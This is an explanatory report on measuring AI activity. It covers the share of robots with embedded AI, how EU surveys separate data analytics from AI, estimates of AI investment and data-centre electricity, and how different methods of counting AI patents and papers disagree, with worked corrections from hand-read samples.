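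The same arm becomes a product with embedded AI when its owner adds a camera and a model trained to recognise loose parts in a bin. The arm looks much the same from the outside, so someone who counts AI robots by walking through a factory will misclassify many of them. Sales figures for industrial robots don't help either, unless the seller records which arms came with such a model.

The EU's business survey for 2026 draws the line in roughly the right place. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025), which fixes the survey's variables, counts machines whose physical movement depends on AI "via autonomous decisions based on observation of surroundings". Its examples are autonomous robots, self-driving vehicles and autonomous drones. A factory manager who took this wording literally could still answer yes for the paint-spraying arm, by counting its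 light beam as observation of surroundings and its stopping as an autonomous decision. The words "AI technologies" in the question are meant to prevent this, but they only help a manager who already knows how the arm works.

### What robot patents add to an AI count

Patents give more detail, because inventors have to describe what is inside the machine. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) splits four decades of patents into core AI, robots with AI functions ("AI-enhanced") and traditional robots. Under the sorting rule, traditional robots don't count as AI.

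They used a database of records from more than 90 patent offices. They counted patent families, meaning all the filings that protect one invention in different countries, so an invention filed in five countries counts once. They identified core AI patents using classification codes that the World Intellectual Property Organization and the UK's Intellectual Property Office had already linked to AI. They found robot patents by searching titles and abstracts for "industrial robot", "service robot", "social robot" and "robot system". They then searched the robot patents for terms connected with AI, and classed patents with such a term as AI-enhanced and the rest as traditional.

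This gave 257,680 families in core AI, 50,733 in traditional robots and 7,626 in AI-enhanced robots. The AI-enhanced share of all robot families is therefore

$$\frac{7{,}626}{7{,}626 + 50{,}733} = \frac{7{,}626}{58{,}359} \approx 13\%.$$

The groups don't overlap, so a monitor can add them up without counting anything twice.

| What the monitor counts as AI | Patent families | Increase over core AI |
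|---|---|---|
| Core AI only | 257,680 | |
| Core AI and AI-enhanced robots | 265,306 | 3% |
| Core AI and all robots | 316,039 | 23% |

Including the AI-enhanced robots hardly changes the total. Adding all of robotics would change it, but 87% of the addition is machinery in which the search found no AI. It would also distort comparisons between countries. Japan had the largest share of traditional robot patents in the 1980s, so a merged count would treat its patents for conventional robot arms as AI patents.

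The figure of 7,626 depends on a narrow choice of words. Guidetti and colleagues preferred a few terms closely tied to AI, among them "cognitive system" and "control theory", to avoid false hits. "Control theory" is an odd choice, because it is also the mathematics behind the paint-spraying arm's corrections. And an inventor can describe a robot that learns to grasp objects without using either phrase. The team also scanned the robot patents with a much longer list, and its tally of words found in abstracts includes "sensor", "cloud" and "robot" itself. Those words cannot all have been used to classify the patents, or almost every robot would have counted as AI-enhanced, but the description of the method does not make clear which ones were. Specialists could find out whether the 13% is too high or too low by reading a few hundred of the robot patents.

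Core AI grew fast, to more than 25,000 new families in 2018. Traditional robots grew gradually over the whole period, while AI-enhanced robots were few and their numbers erratic until about 2010, then rose steeply. Guidetti and colleagues report that the gap between the two groups of robots narrowed substantially, but they plot the totals on a logarithmic scale, so the narrowing shows that the ratio between them shrank, not necessarily the difference. Over the whole dataset, traditional families still outnumber AI-enhanced ones by almost seven to one.

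Counting traditional and AI-enhanced robots in a single series would hide the rapid growth of the AI-enhanced ones. Suppose annual filings for traditional robots rise from 1,000 to 1,200 while those for AI-enhanced robots rise from 20 to 200. The merged series grows from 1,020 to 1,400, or 37%. A reader would see moderately strong growth in robotics but not the tenfold increase in AI-enhanced robots.

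### China, the United States and the limits of a proxy

Counting embedded AI separately takes work. Estimating it from core AI is simpler but assumes that the two rise together. Guidetti and colleagues tested a similar assumption. They checked whether pairs of series were cointegrated, meaning that each series may drift upwards by itself, but the distance between the two keeps returning to the same level.

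Among patents by Chinese applicants, core AI and AI-enhanced robots are cointegrated. The test statistic is −4.7, and more negative values are stronger evidence of cointegration. Among patents by US applicants it is −0.8, which is no evidence. The test also finds no cointegration for Europe, Japan or South Korea when patents are sorted by the applicant's country, or for the world as a whole when all filings are included.

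The team attributes the contrast to how the two countries organise innovation. Universities account for about 23% of AI patent families in China and 2% in the US, while companies account for 24% in China and 49% in the US. The team argues that the Chinese state links universities, established manufacturers and technology firms, so advances in AI reach robots quickly, whereas American firms compete with each other and coordinate less.

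The explanation is plausible, but the tests don't establish it, and the team acknowledges that the tests cannot identify causes. Each series has at most 39 annual values, and outside the US some early values are zero. With so few points, failure to find a shared trend is weak evidence that none exists. A safer conclusion is that growth in core AI patents is not a dependable guide to growth in AI-enhanced robots, at least outside China, so monitors need to count the embedded layer separately.

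The analysis stops at 2018 because many filings from 2019 had not yet reached the database, so it predates the language models that engineers now connect to robots. Guidetti and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI patents in robotics and control methods grew by about 55% a year between 2013 and 2016. At that rate, they would multiply about ninefold in five years. The 13% is therefore a historical figure and doesn't measure the share of robots with AI in 2026.

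### How official surveys separate data analytics from AI

Big data is harder to separate from AI than robotics is, since robots at least look different from software. The people who analyse large datasets and the people who build AI often do the same work with the same tools. EU statistical offices deal with this by asking about "data analytics" and AI in separate questions.

In its *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), Luxembourg's statistical office, STATEC, defines data analytics as the use of technologies, techniques or software tools to extract patterns, trends and insights from data, so that a firm can draw conclusions, make predictions and decide better. STATEC asks about data analytics, cloud computing and AI in separate sections of the questionnaire. It also has a question on business intelligence software, which gathers a firm's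 data and presents the findings in reports, charts and dashboards.

Predictions are also the first output in the OECD's definition of an AI system, so the wording alone doesn't separate AI from data analytics. In practice, the AI questions differ by naming particular technologies. For 2026, the European Commission's regulation has two variables for data analytics (by the firm's own staff and by an outside company) and eight for AI. Seven of these cover text analysis; speech recognition; generation of text, speech or code; generation of images and sound; image recognition; automation of workflows or help with decisions; and self-moving machines. The eighth is machine learning for data analysis, which overlaps with data analytics.

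Other overlaps depend on what data a firm analyses. The Commission's list of data analytics sources includes customer reviews, comments and images from social media, sensor readings and satellite pictures. The table sorts some examples by the wording of the variables.

| Activity | Data analytics | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sales by region on a dashboard | Yes | No |
| Forecasting demand with a model trained on past sales | Yes | Yes |
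| Text mining of customer reviews | Yes | Yes |
| Image recognition on satellite pictures of crops | Yes | Yes |
| Turning recorded speech into text | No | Yes |
| Generating pictures for an advertisement | No | Yes |
| Steering a warehouse robot that avoids obstacles | No | Yes |

Regression, which the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act partly exclude from AI, is also hard to classify in surveys. An analyst who fits a regression to last year's sales is doing data analytics but may not think of it as machine learning, so two firms that do identical work can answer the machine-learning question differently. A statistical office could reduce this problem by stating in the question whether regression counts.

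Each firm answers all the questions, so Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, can also combine the answers. AllThatStats' *Statistical classification of economic activities in the European Community (NACE Rev. 2)* lists a Eurostat indicator for firms that use AI and perform data analytics. DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity* lists another for firms that perform data analytics but neither use AI nor buy the more advanced kinds of cloud computing. Indicators like these are a better source for the overlap than the separate percentages, which only limit how large or small it can be.

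The share of firms using at least one of two technologies can often only be narrowed to a wide range. In Ireland in 2025, just over 20% of firms used AI and 27% used business intelligence software, according to Waterford News & Star's *More than 20% of businesses in Ireland used AI in 2025*. The share using at least one could be anywhere from 27%, if every AI user also used the software, to about 47%, if none did. The same uncertainty exists within data analytics. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises boost high speed connectivity and expand use of AI* (2025) reports that 33.7% of Cypriot firms relied on their own employees for data analytics and 16% on outside specialists. The combined share is 49.7% only if no firm did both.

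Merging data analytics with AI inflates the level of AI use and flattens its growth. Some 7.7% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2021 and 20% in 2025, as The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports from Eurostat's figures. Assume, for the sake of the arithmetic, that 35% of firms performed data analytics in both years and that 60% of AI users were among them. The merged share is then

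$$35 + 0.4 \times 7.7 \approx 38\% \text{ in 2021}, \qquad 35 + 0.4 \times 20 = 43\% \text{ in 2025}.$$

AI use grew by 160%, while the merged measure grew by 13%. The merged measure would also reflect how use of the older software varies with firm size. In 2025, 11% of small EU firms used business intelligence software, compared with 69% of large ones, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*.

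Separating AI from other computing matters for policy because the Commission's regulation lists the take-up of cloud computing, data analytics and AI together among the EU's digital targets for 2030. The percentage of firms that use any of the three can rise because more firms pay for online e-mail, a cloud service, even if no more of them use AI.

### How much investment is AI investment

Tracking money in AI requires knowing the AI part of each total, which accounts rarely show. Firms seldom disclose what they spend on AI, and public announcements mix money already spent with multi-year budgets and political plans. According to *What gets measured gets managed*, a post on joint work by the OECD and the European Commission, such figures often lack consistency and independent verification.

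That joint work is the method that Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, applied to the 27 EU countries. They started from official totals for ten kinds of spending, including computer hardware, software and databases, research and development (R&D), the pay of computing specialists and staff training. They then multiplied each total by an AI intensity coefficient, an estimate of the fraction that goes to AI:

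$$\text{AI investment} = \sum_i \text{total spending}_i \times c_i$$

For hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, the coefficient is a country's number of AI patents divided by its number of information and communication technology (ICT) patents. For R&D, it is the average of AI's share of all patents and its share of all scientific publications.

In Germany, for example, AI patents equal 20.5% of ICT patents, so the coefficient for hardware is 0.205. AI makes up 2.5% of all German patents and 15.1% of publications, and the average of these shares gives a coefficient of 0.088 for R&D. The published results imply the totals in the table.

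| Germany, 2023 | Total spending | Coefficient | AI part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | €11.2 billion | 0.205 | €2.3 billion |
| R&D | €122.8 billion | 0.088 | €10.8 billion |
| Both | €134.0 billion | | €13.1 billion |

Counting all German computer hardware as AI infrastructure would overstate the AI part nearly fivefold on this estimate. The coefficients are crude, but an explicit guess of 0.205 is better than implicitly assuming 1.

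The method assumes that a product type's share of spending roughly matches its share of the products on the market, so that if 20% of software products include AI, about 20% of software spending is on AI. It also assumes that patents show what is on the market. The first assumption means counting the full price of a product that contains some AI as AI spending, which is the mistake in the carmaker example. The second does not account for differences between countries in what they patent and what they publish freely.

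Some of the results are impossible. Lithuania's hardware coefficient is 1.333, because separate lists define AI patents and ICT patents, and the country had more AI patents than ICT patents. This puts its AI hardware spending at €429 million, a third more than its entire spending on computer hardware. Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so its coefficient is 0 and its firms appear to have bought no AI hardware or software. Its total AI investment comes out at €69 million, compared with €3,851 million for Lithuania, a country not much larger. A coefficient that is 0 or greater than 1 means the proxy has failed for that country and needs replacing.

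Fonteneau and colleagues tried averaging the patent shares with other measures, such as the share of computing specialists who work on AI. The EU total fell by only 6%, but Lithuania's figure fell by 36% and Romania's rose by 77%. The EU total is therefore less sensitive to this change than the figures for small countries, but partly because its largest item, the pay of AI specialists (about €101 billion, or 39% of the total), stayed the same in both versions. The team had no direct count of these specialists, so it estimated their number from places in university programmes with AI content. By this method, 57% of Romania's computing specialists and 24% of Germany's are AI specialists, which is hard to believe.

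Their overall estimate for the EU in 2023 is €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. They obtained the range by raising and lowering the coefficients by how much they vary between countries. The range doesn't cover the possibility that patents are the wrong proxy altogether. Slovenia's figure is among the least credible, but it has the narrowest range of any country, at plus or minus 2.4%, because a coefficient of zero stays at zero when multiplied.

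An earlier estimate by the JRC's AI Watch put EU investment in AI at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in 2020. Most of the eighteenfold increase from that estimate to the newer one for 2023 is a series break. In the newer work's own time series, even the fastest-growing item increased only about two and a half times between 2019 and 2023. A smaller fault makes growth look too low. The estimate for data and equipment fell in 2023 largely because the share of AI patents fell, but the 2023 coefficients use patent data from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

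Direct figures for AI will take years. In March 2025, the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version of the System of National Accounts, the rulebook for measuring economies, which recognises AI as an asset for the first time. Its guidance lists AI separately within computer software. The cost of producing training data goes to a separate class for data, so the AI figure excludes this enabling technology. The guidance defines AI by its likeness to human recognition, reasoning and communication, so the accounts will not use the OECD's definition. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates by 2029 or 2030 and think they will be low because the accounts value AI at its production cost.

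### Data centres and electricity

Data centres are the enabling technology that people most often mistake for AI. The EU's survey for 2026 lists eleven cloud services that firms buy from them, including e-mail, office software, accounting, customer records, security, file storage and hosted databases. Only one of the eleven, software that generates text, images, video, sound or code, is explicitly AI. Two others, rented computing power and platforms for developing applications, can be used for AI or for anything else. The list doesn't show how much capacity each service uses, and one AI service may need far more than all of a firm's e-mail, but it does show that a data centre and its contents can't simply be treated as AI.

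A company's capital spending overstates its AI spending because some of the money goes to things other than computing, and some of the computing isn't used for AI. Suppose a retailer that also rents out computing power spends $100 billion in 2026, with $20 billion going to warehouses and lorries and $80 billion to data centres. If half the data-centre capacity runs AI, AI spending is $40 billion, and counting the whole budget as AI gives a figure 2.5 times the actual amount.

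Adding up several companies' figures also counts the same chips more than once. For example, a chip maker sells $10 billion of chips to a cloud company, which records $10 billion of capital spending and then rents the chips to an AI developer for $4 billion a year. The three figures add up to $24 billion, but only $10 billion worth of chips was bought. A monitor can avoid this by counting money at only one point in the chain, usually where a company buys equipment for long-term use.

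Electricity needs the same treatment. A hypothetical site has a grid connection of 200 megawatts (MW). In the first year, its AI servers draw 40 MW on average and its other computers draw 60 MW. Cooling and other overheads add 30%, so the site draws 130 MW, of which AI accounts for 52 MW. In the second year, the AI servers' draw doubles and nothing else changes. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this gives the following totals in gigawatt-hours (GWh).

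| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, as if always in full use | 1,752 GWh | 1,752 GWh | 0% |
| All electricity at the site | 1,139 GWh | 1,594 GWh | 40% |
| Electricity for AI, with its share of overheads | 456 GWh | 911 GWh | 100% |

In the first year, the site's total power use overstates AI's use by a factor of 2.5, and the capacity of its grid connection overstates it by a factor of 3.8. Both also understate the growth in AI's use. Announcements usually give the connection's capacity because the developer knows it before the site has used any power, but it is the worst of the three measures for tracking AI.

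The bottom row requires someone to decide which servers are AI servers. Sorting them by chip is practical for outside analysts, who can estimate how many specialised chips a site holds and how much power each one draws. But the same chips also run scientific simulations and render graphics, while ordinary processors prepare training data and run the tools that AI agents call on. Sorting by the work each server does is more accurate, but only the operator can do it. A monitor who has to sort by chip should publish the assumed share of AI work as a separate number, so that it can be corrected later without redoing the whole series.

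Figures for data-centre electricity also leave out the AI that runs in phones, cars and robots. Estimating AI's total energy use therefore requires a separate estimate for AI on those devices. The omission doesn't matter when estimating the load on the electricity grid near a new data centre.

### Which layers to publish

For someone who follows research, core AI is the most useful category, because changes in method appear there before they reach products. A safety regulator mainly needs data on embedded AI, because cars and medical devices can injure people directly. An energy ministry needs data on enabling technology, with the AI share in a separate column.

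A single number that adds the three layers suits none of these readers, because the largest layer will dominate it. When the layers are measured by spending, that is usually enabling technology. If chip prices double while companies buy the same number of chips, the total will rise sharply even if nobody built more AI. A monitor who must publish one number can test it by recalculating it with prices and the enabling layer held constant. If most of the growth disappears, it mainly reflected the cost of equipment.

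## Counting AI research papers and patents

Databases of papers and patents are convenient for measuring the growth of core AI, but they have no reliable label for AI documents. Analysts can identify these documents by searching for keywords, selecting classification codes, following citations to AI research or training a classifier. The choice of method can change the count more than a decade of real growth does.

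*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024) applied one version of each method to the same set of patents, all those granted by the US patent office (USPTO) from 1990 to 2019. Any differences between the four counts therefore come from the methods.

### Four ways to find an AI document

A keyword search counts a document if its text contains a term from a list. Hötte and colleagues searched the titles, abstracts, claims and full descriptions of patents for more than forty terms, which Cockburn, Henderson and Stern had compiled in 2018 and grouped under symbolic systems, learning and robotics. The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it can count patents whose long descriptions mention a technique only in passing, such as a lawnmower patent which notes that a neural network could also steer the mower.

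A single keyword can greatly distort a patent count. The list includes "robot", which also matches machines that infer nothing, such as a paint-spraying arm. About 31% of the keyword patents fall in the classification's section for "performing operations", which covers much industrial machinery, compared with 4% to 11% for the other methods. The robot maker Fanuc is among the ten leading firms in the keyword set but not in the other three sets. The team found that four terms (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) retrieve most of the patents, so dropping "robot" alone could change the count considerably.

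A keyword list also misses documents as the field's vocabulary changes. Among the matches for symbolic systems, the share of "pattern recognition" fell from 74% in the 1990s to 53% in the 2010s, while "natural language processing" rose from 3.7% to 19%. Neither this list nor the AI Watch list contains "language model".

Classification codes avoid this dependence on the inventor's wording. Patent offices assign each patent to one or more technical classes, and a monitor can select the classes that cover AI. The World Intellectual Property Organization's (WIPO) 2019 method combines codes with keywords. Some codes and phrases are enough on their own to count a patent as AI, while others count only in combination.

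Patent codes tend to miss AI inventions that a patent office has classified by what they are used for. The WIPO method only accepts patents with a code from the "physics" section, which includes computing, and 95% of the method's patents appear in that section in the team's data. The method would leave out a patent on a learned model that controls a chemical plant if the patent had only chemistry codes. Codes also lag behind research, because a new technique has no class until an office creates one.

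The third method, following citations, is based on the idea that AI inventions build on AI research. A patent counts if it cites at least one paper that the publications database Web of Science places in the field "Computer Science; Artificial Intelligence". The method uses only citation links with an estimated precision of 99.5% and recall of 93%. Those figures measure how accurately patents were matched to the papers they cite, not whether the patents are about AI. A drug patent that cites one paper on a clustering algorithm would count. The pharmaceutical industry accounts for 17% of the patents in this set and about 1% of those in each of the other sets.

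Identifying AI patents by their citations can miss even more patents than it wrongly includes. Only about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cite any scientific work, so the method cannot find AI patents among the other two-thirds, even when their text clearly describes AI.

A trained classifier learns the category from examples. The USPTO built one for eight fields, such as speech, vision, planning and AI hardware. For each field, its staff chose a seed set of patents that several classification systems all placed in that field. They drew counterexamples at random from patents not linked to the seeds by family, classification code or citation. The program learned to distinguish the two sets using the patents' citations and the words of their abstracts and claims. People then checked a small sample of the results.

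Such a classifier can identify an AI patent that contains none of the expected terms. It also inherits any mistakes in its examples, and it's hard to find out why it classified a particular patent as AI. The USPTO's version includes many applications of AI, so it counts much of what the previous section called embedded AI. Because its seeds came from classification codes, its agreement with a code-based method is weaker confirmation than it seems.

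### One set of patents, four counts

The table gives the number of patents each method found and how much the annual number grew within each decade.

| Method | Patents, 1990–2019 | Growth, 1990s | Growth, 2000s | Growth, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 98% | 39% | 377% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 238% | 121% | 302% |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 669% | 132% | 91% |
| USPTO classifier | 595,047 | 387% | 116% | 107% |

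The largest count is eleven times the smallest. In 2019 alone, AI made up about 3% of all US patents by the narrowest method and 16.6% by the broadest. (An appendix to the paper still gives 67,187 patents for the keyword search, probably from an earlier version. That is 24% more than the figure in the table, for what is meant to be the same search.)

Together, the four methods find about 732,000 patents, but all four agree on only 10,062 of them, or 1.37%. This is partly because the four sets differ greatly in size, which limits their overlap. Even with the greatest possible overlap, where every keyword patent is in the other three sets and the USPTO set contains every patent found, the methods would agree on only 54,145 of 595,047 patents, or 9%. The 1.37% should be compared with this maximum, and it is still far lower.

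Comparing two methods at a time removes some of the problem. The team used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of patents in both sets by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The WIPO and science sets are close enough in size that their similarity could reach 89% (158,652 / 178,004). But every pair's similarity stayed at or below about 20% throughout the thirty years. At 20%, the WIPO and science sets would share about 56,000 patents, roughly a third of each.

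Using a broad method doesn't solve this, because even the USPTO classifier, which has by far the largest set, leaves out about 137,000 patents that another method counts as AI. Some of those will be false hits by the other methods, such as the paint-spraying arms, but nobody can tell how many without reading a sample.

The methods also differ on whether growth sped up or slowed down. The keyword and WIPO methods show much faster growth in the 2010s than in the decade before, while the science-citation method and the USPTO classifier show slower growth. An analyst using the keyword series would therefore try to explain a boom, while one using the science-citation series would try to explain a slowdown, perhaps by the field's narrowing to a few commercial techniques.

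Part of the boom probably comes from the keyword list itself. Its terms date from 2018 and focus on themes that had become dominant over the preceding decade, so it finds more patents from years when inventors used those terms. Hötte and colleagues acknowledge that the strong results for keywords may reflect a short-term trend. Applying the age test in 2025 to all earlier years similarly understates past AI activity.

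The evidence that the methods show opposite trends is weaker than the evidence that they give different levels. In the 2010s, patents grew by an average of 21% a year in the keyword set, 18% in the WIPO set, 12% in the USPTO set and 11% in the science set. But annual figures vary widely, and with only about ten per method, the team found no statistically significant difference between any two methods for that decade. All US patents grew by an average of 8% a year, so the USPTO and science sets grew only three or four percentage points faster than patenting in general. Monitors can show this small gap by publishing AI's share of all patents next to the raw count.

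The data stop in 2019, before the boom in chatbots, and a patent granted in 2019 usually describes an invention that is some years older. These growth rates therefore don't describe AI patents today. The comparison remains useful because monitors still choose among the same four methods.

### What the four methods agree on

Every counting method shows that AI patents were few in the 1990s and that their growth slowed temporarily in the early 2000s before picking up. Companies own 85% to 91% of them. Most belong to the computer industry, and applicants from the United States account for 62% to 75%.

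Hötte and colleagues also asked whether AI is a general purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions there, as electricity did. They conclude that it is, by all four methods. One of their measures is a generality index, which looks at the fields of the patents that cite AI patents. If $s_j$ is the share of citations from field $j$, the index is

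$$G = 1 - \sum_j s_j^2.$$

The index is 0 when all citations come from a single field and 0.875 when they are spread evenly over eight. The keyword set scores highest at 0.81 and the USPTO set lowest at 0.73. But US patents as a whole score about 0.82, which the team considers natural because they cover every field. The index is therefore better for ranking the four methods than for showing that AI is unusually general, and the case for AI as a general purpose technology depends more on its growth and the team's other measures.

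The four methods also agree on the leading firms. IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the top five in every set, and IBM's share of company-owned AI patents ranges from 5% to 9%. The four largest firms together hold between 12% and 18% of company patents. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' shares, is between 0.007 and 0.014. A field of 71 equally large firms would also score 0.014 (1/71). The paper describes AI inventions as concentrated in a few firms and takes this to confirm worries about competition, but "concentrated" seems too strong given these figures.

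None of the sets shows patent concentration rising over the three decades, which is reassuring. But as the team points out, a company can dominate AI through its chips, data or platforms without owning an unusual number of patents.

The methods agree less further down the rankings. Samsung is in the top five by keywords, WIPO and the USPTO classifier, but outside the top ten by science citations, where Apple is fourth. A bank or investor looking for promising firms would get a different list from each method.

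Search methods that agree can still share a bias that comes from the database, and changing the method cannot reveal it. For example, Chinese applicants account for only 1% or 2% of the patents in all four sets, but all four come from the US patent office, where Chinese inventors have less reason to file than at home. The result therefore does not indicate China's share of the world's AI patents.

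### The latest worldwide counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts AI patents granted worldwide using PATSTAT, a European Patent Office database that covers many countries. The count rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, which was 8.2% more than in 2023. China accounted for 74.2% of the 2024 total and the United States for 12.1%.

Counting citations instead of patents reverses the order. US patents received 52% of the citations that later patents made to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 30%. Stanford HAI warns that inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country and that researchers dispute whether citations measure impact. Which measure of leadership to use depends on the purpose: the count for monitoring the amount of patenting activity, or citations, with those warnings attached, for monitoring which inventions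 others build on.

Even a careful report needs checking before its numbers go into a series. The text of the AI Index gives 15,290 AI patents for the United States in 2024, but the chart gives 15,920. The stated share of 12.1% fits the chart, so the text probably has two digits swapped. The USPTO classifier found almost 20,000 AI patents a year on average between 1990 and 2019, when the field was much smaller. The two sources may assign foreign applicants to countries differently, but the gap still shows why patent series from different sources should not be joined.

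To count AI papers, Stanford HAI takes records from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and classifies them with the CSO Classifier, which uses a map of 15,000 computer science topics and the relations between them. The program looks for exact topic names in the title and abstract. It then infers related topics from the meaning of the words, removes topics that don't fit with the rest, and adds the broader topics that include the remaining ones. A paper on "prompt engineering" can therefore count as AI even if it never uses the term "artificial intelligence". Because the method combines a keyword search with a trained model of word meanings, it probably makes some of the errors of both.

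By this method, the number of English-language AI publications worldwide rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. The number grew 6.3% in 2024, when AI publications made up 40.9% of all computer science publications.

The OECD's AI observatory, OECD.AI, also uses OpenAlex but has a narrower rule. Its *OpenAlex Methodological note* explains that OpenAlex tags each paper with topics, and that OECD.AI counts a paper only if one of its tags belongs to the field "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Papers on computer vision, speech recognition or language processing, which a broader rule would include, count only if they also belong to one of those two fields. OECD.AI says its results are likely to be conservative.

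The narrow rule excludes papers from neighbouring fields that merely use cameras or microphones. But it can miss papers by researchers who take machine learning for granted, since they may mention only their application in the title and abstract. Recall could therefore fall as AI becomes routine, which is another example of the AI effect.

OECD.AI also warns of a drop in OpenAlex's data for 2024, which it attributes to changes in how the database collects and processes records. Counts for 2024 are therefore not directly comparable with those for earlier years. Stanford HAI uses the same database and reports slower growth that year. The slowdown may be real, but it's weak evidence that AI research is levelling off until someone recalculates it with a stable set of journals and conferences.

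Three details of the paper counts can mislead a reader who only sees the charts.

A topic's percentage may be its share of topic labels rather than its share of papers. Stanford HAI puts machine learning at 37% of AI research in 2024, but its chart shows 195,890 papers on machine learning, which is 76% of the 258,000 AI papers. The percentages differ because one paper can have several topic labels. The ten topics in the chart add up to about 529,000 labels, and 195,890 is 37% of that. Both percentages are correct, but saying that 37% of AI papers are about machine learning would understate the share by about half.

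Each country's share of AI publications depends on how papers with no known country are counted. In 2024, OpenAlex had no country for 39.3% of AI publications, a jump that Stanford HAI thinks reflects changes in the database's coverage. The US share fell by three percentage points to 7.3%, and China's share was 17.8%. Among papers whose country is known, the shares are 12% and 29%. Some of the fall in the US share could therefore be due to missing country data, and a monitor should publish the shares with and without the unknown papers.

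Counts also differ in how they treat papers with authors from several countries. Suppose a paper has four authors working in the United States, one in China and one in France. Stanford HAI counts it once for each country, so the country figures add up to more than the number of papers. OECD.AI offers a fractional count, which gives 4/6 of the paper to the United States and 1/6 each to China and France. Counting a paper once for each country favours countries whose researchers often collaborate with researchers abroad.

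The main series of the AI Index also covers only AI publications within computer science. According to a summary by the United Nations University, the report's chapter on science finds that AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025 and made up between 5.8% and 8.8% of research output. This suggests that a monitor who follows only computer science could miss much of the spread of AI into other research. It doesn't prove that AI is growing faster in the natural sciences than in computer science, because the figures for the two fields cover different years.

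### Correcting a count with a hand-read sample

Once a monitor has chosen a definition, it can turn a raw count into an estimate of the true number by having specialists read samples. For example, if a search retrieves 50,000 papers from a database of one million, the specialists would read a random sample of those 50,000 and another of the remaining 950,000.

| Group | Papers | Read by hand | Of these, truly AI | Estimated AI papers |
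|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 50,000 | 400 | 320 (80%) | 40,000 |
| Not retrieved | 950,000 | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 19,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,400 | | 59,000 |

Precision is 80%. Recall is 40,000 / 59,000, or about 68%. The corrected count follows from turning round the formula that links a raw count to the true number:

$$\text{truly AI} = \text{retrieved} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = 50{,}000 \times \frac{0.80}{0.678} \approx 59{,}000$$

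The raw count was 15% too low. A monitor who had measured only precision would have "corrected" it to 40,000 and made it worse.

The estimate of 59,000 AI papers has a wide margin of error, nearly all of it from the papers that the search left out, because each AI paper found in that sample stands for 950 others. Allowing for ordinary sampling error, the search retrieved 40,000 AI papers, give or take 2,000, and missed 19,000, give or take about 8,000. The combined range is roughly 50,500 to 67,500.

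Looking where the missing papers are likely to be would narrow this range more efficiently than reading more papers at random. Suppose a much looser search retrieves another 50,000 papers, leaving 900,000 that neither search retrieves. The specialists read 500 of the additional 50,000 and find 180 about AI, which implies 18,000. They read 1,000 of the remaining 900,000 and find one, which implies 900. The new total is 58,900, almost the same as before, but the range shrinks by about half, to roughly 56,000 to 64,000. The looser search is useful even if its own count would be far too high.

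A language model given the written definition can label many more papers than a person can. Its labels need testing against human ones, because even a small error rate can greatly distort the count when AI papers are rare. For example, a model might accept 95% of AI papers and wrongly accept 2% of the others. Among the 950,000 papers that the first search left out, it would accept 18,050 of the 19,000 AI papers and 18,620 of the 931,000 others. Its total of 36,670 would be almost twice the true number, even though it labelled about 98% of the papers correctly.

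A monitor who knows both error rates can undo the damage. The model accepted 3.86% of the papers, so

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.0386 - 0.02}{0.95 - 0.02} = 0.02,$$

which gives 19,000 again. But the correction is sensitive. If the monitor believes that the false-alarm rate is 3% when it is really 2%, the formula gives about 8,900 papers. People therefore have to read enough papers that are *not* about AI to measure the false-alarm rate accurately, which is tedious and easy to skip. A new version of the model also needs a new test, since a change in its error rates would appear in the series as a change in research.

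Precision and recall can change over time, so correcting a growth rate requires samples from more than one year. If the specialists have little time for reading, they should read samples from only the first and last years of the series.

### Reporting more than one definition

Correction removes errors measured against one definition, but it doesn't determine what the definition should be. Suppose a second search returns 100,000 papers from the same database, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 85%. Its corrected count is 100,000 × 0.50 / 0.85, or about 58,800, which agrees with the first search's corrected count because both teams were trying to find the same papers. If the second team had counted every paper that *uses* AI, its readers would have accepted different papers, and the corrected counts would still have differed.

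The four patent methods must disagree partly because of classification errors and partly because they define AI differently. Counting paint-spraying arms as AI is an error under nearly any definition. Whether a patent on an ordinary product with a learned component counts as an AI patent depends on the definition, and reading the patent more closely won't settle it. Hötte and colleagues did not try to find the best definition, and they recommend using several methods before drawing conclusions.

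It is better to count AI papers and patents under at least two definitions, one narrow and one broad, and publish both results. In this patent data, AI patents grew by between 91% and 377% in the 2010s and made up between 3% and 17% of US patents in 2019, depending on the definition. Ranges like these are harder to publicize than a single figure, but also much harder to misuse, because readers can see that AI patents grew under every definition but that growth didn't accelerate under all of them.

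The range should not run from the number of patents that all methods identify to the number that at least one identifies. Here that would be 10,062 to 732,000, which is too wide to be useful. The lower figure also isn't a reliable count of core AI patents, because it includes only patents that cite an AI paper, and most patents cite no scientific work.

Stanford HAI already counts AI models under two definitions. One series includes every release documented by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the other includes only "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for reasons such as record performance or many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the two series can change differently from year to year, because the broad one follows the growing base of developers and the narrow one is more sensitive to changes at the frontier. Counts of AI papers and patents should come with a similar warning.

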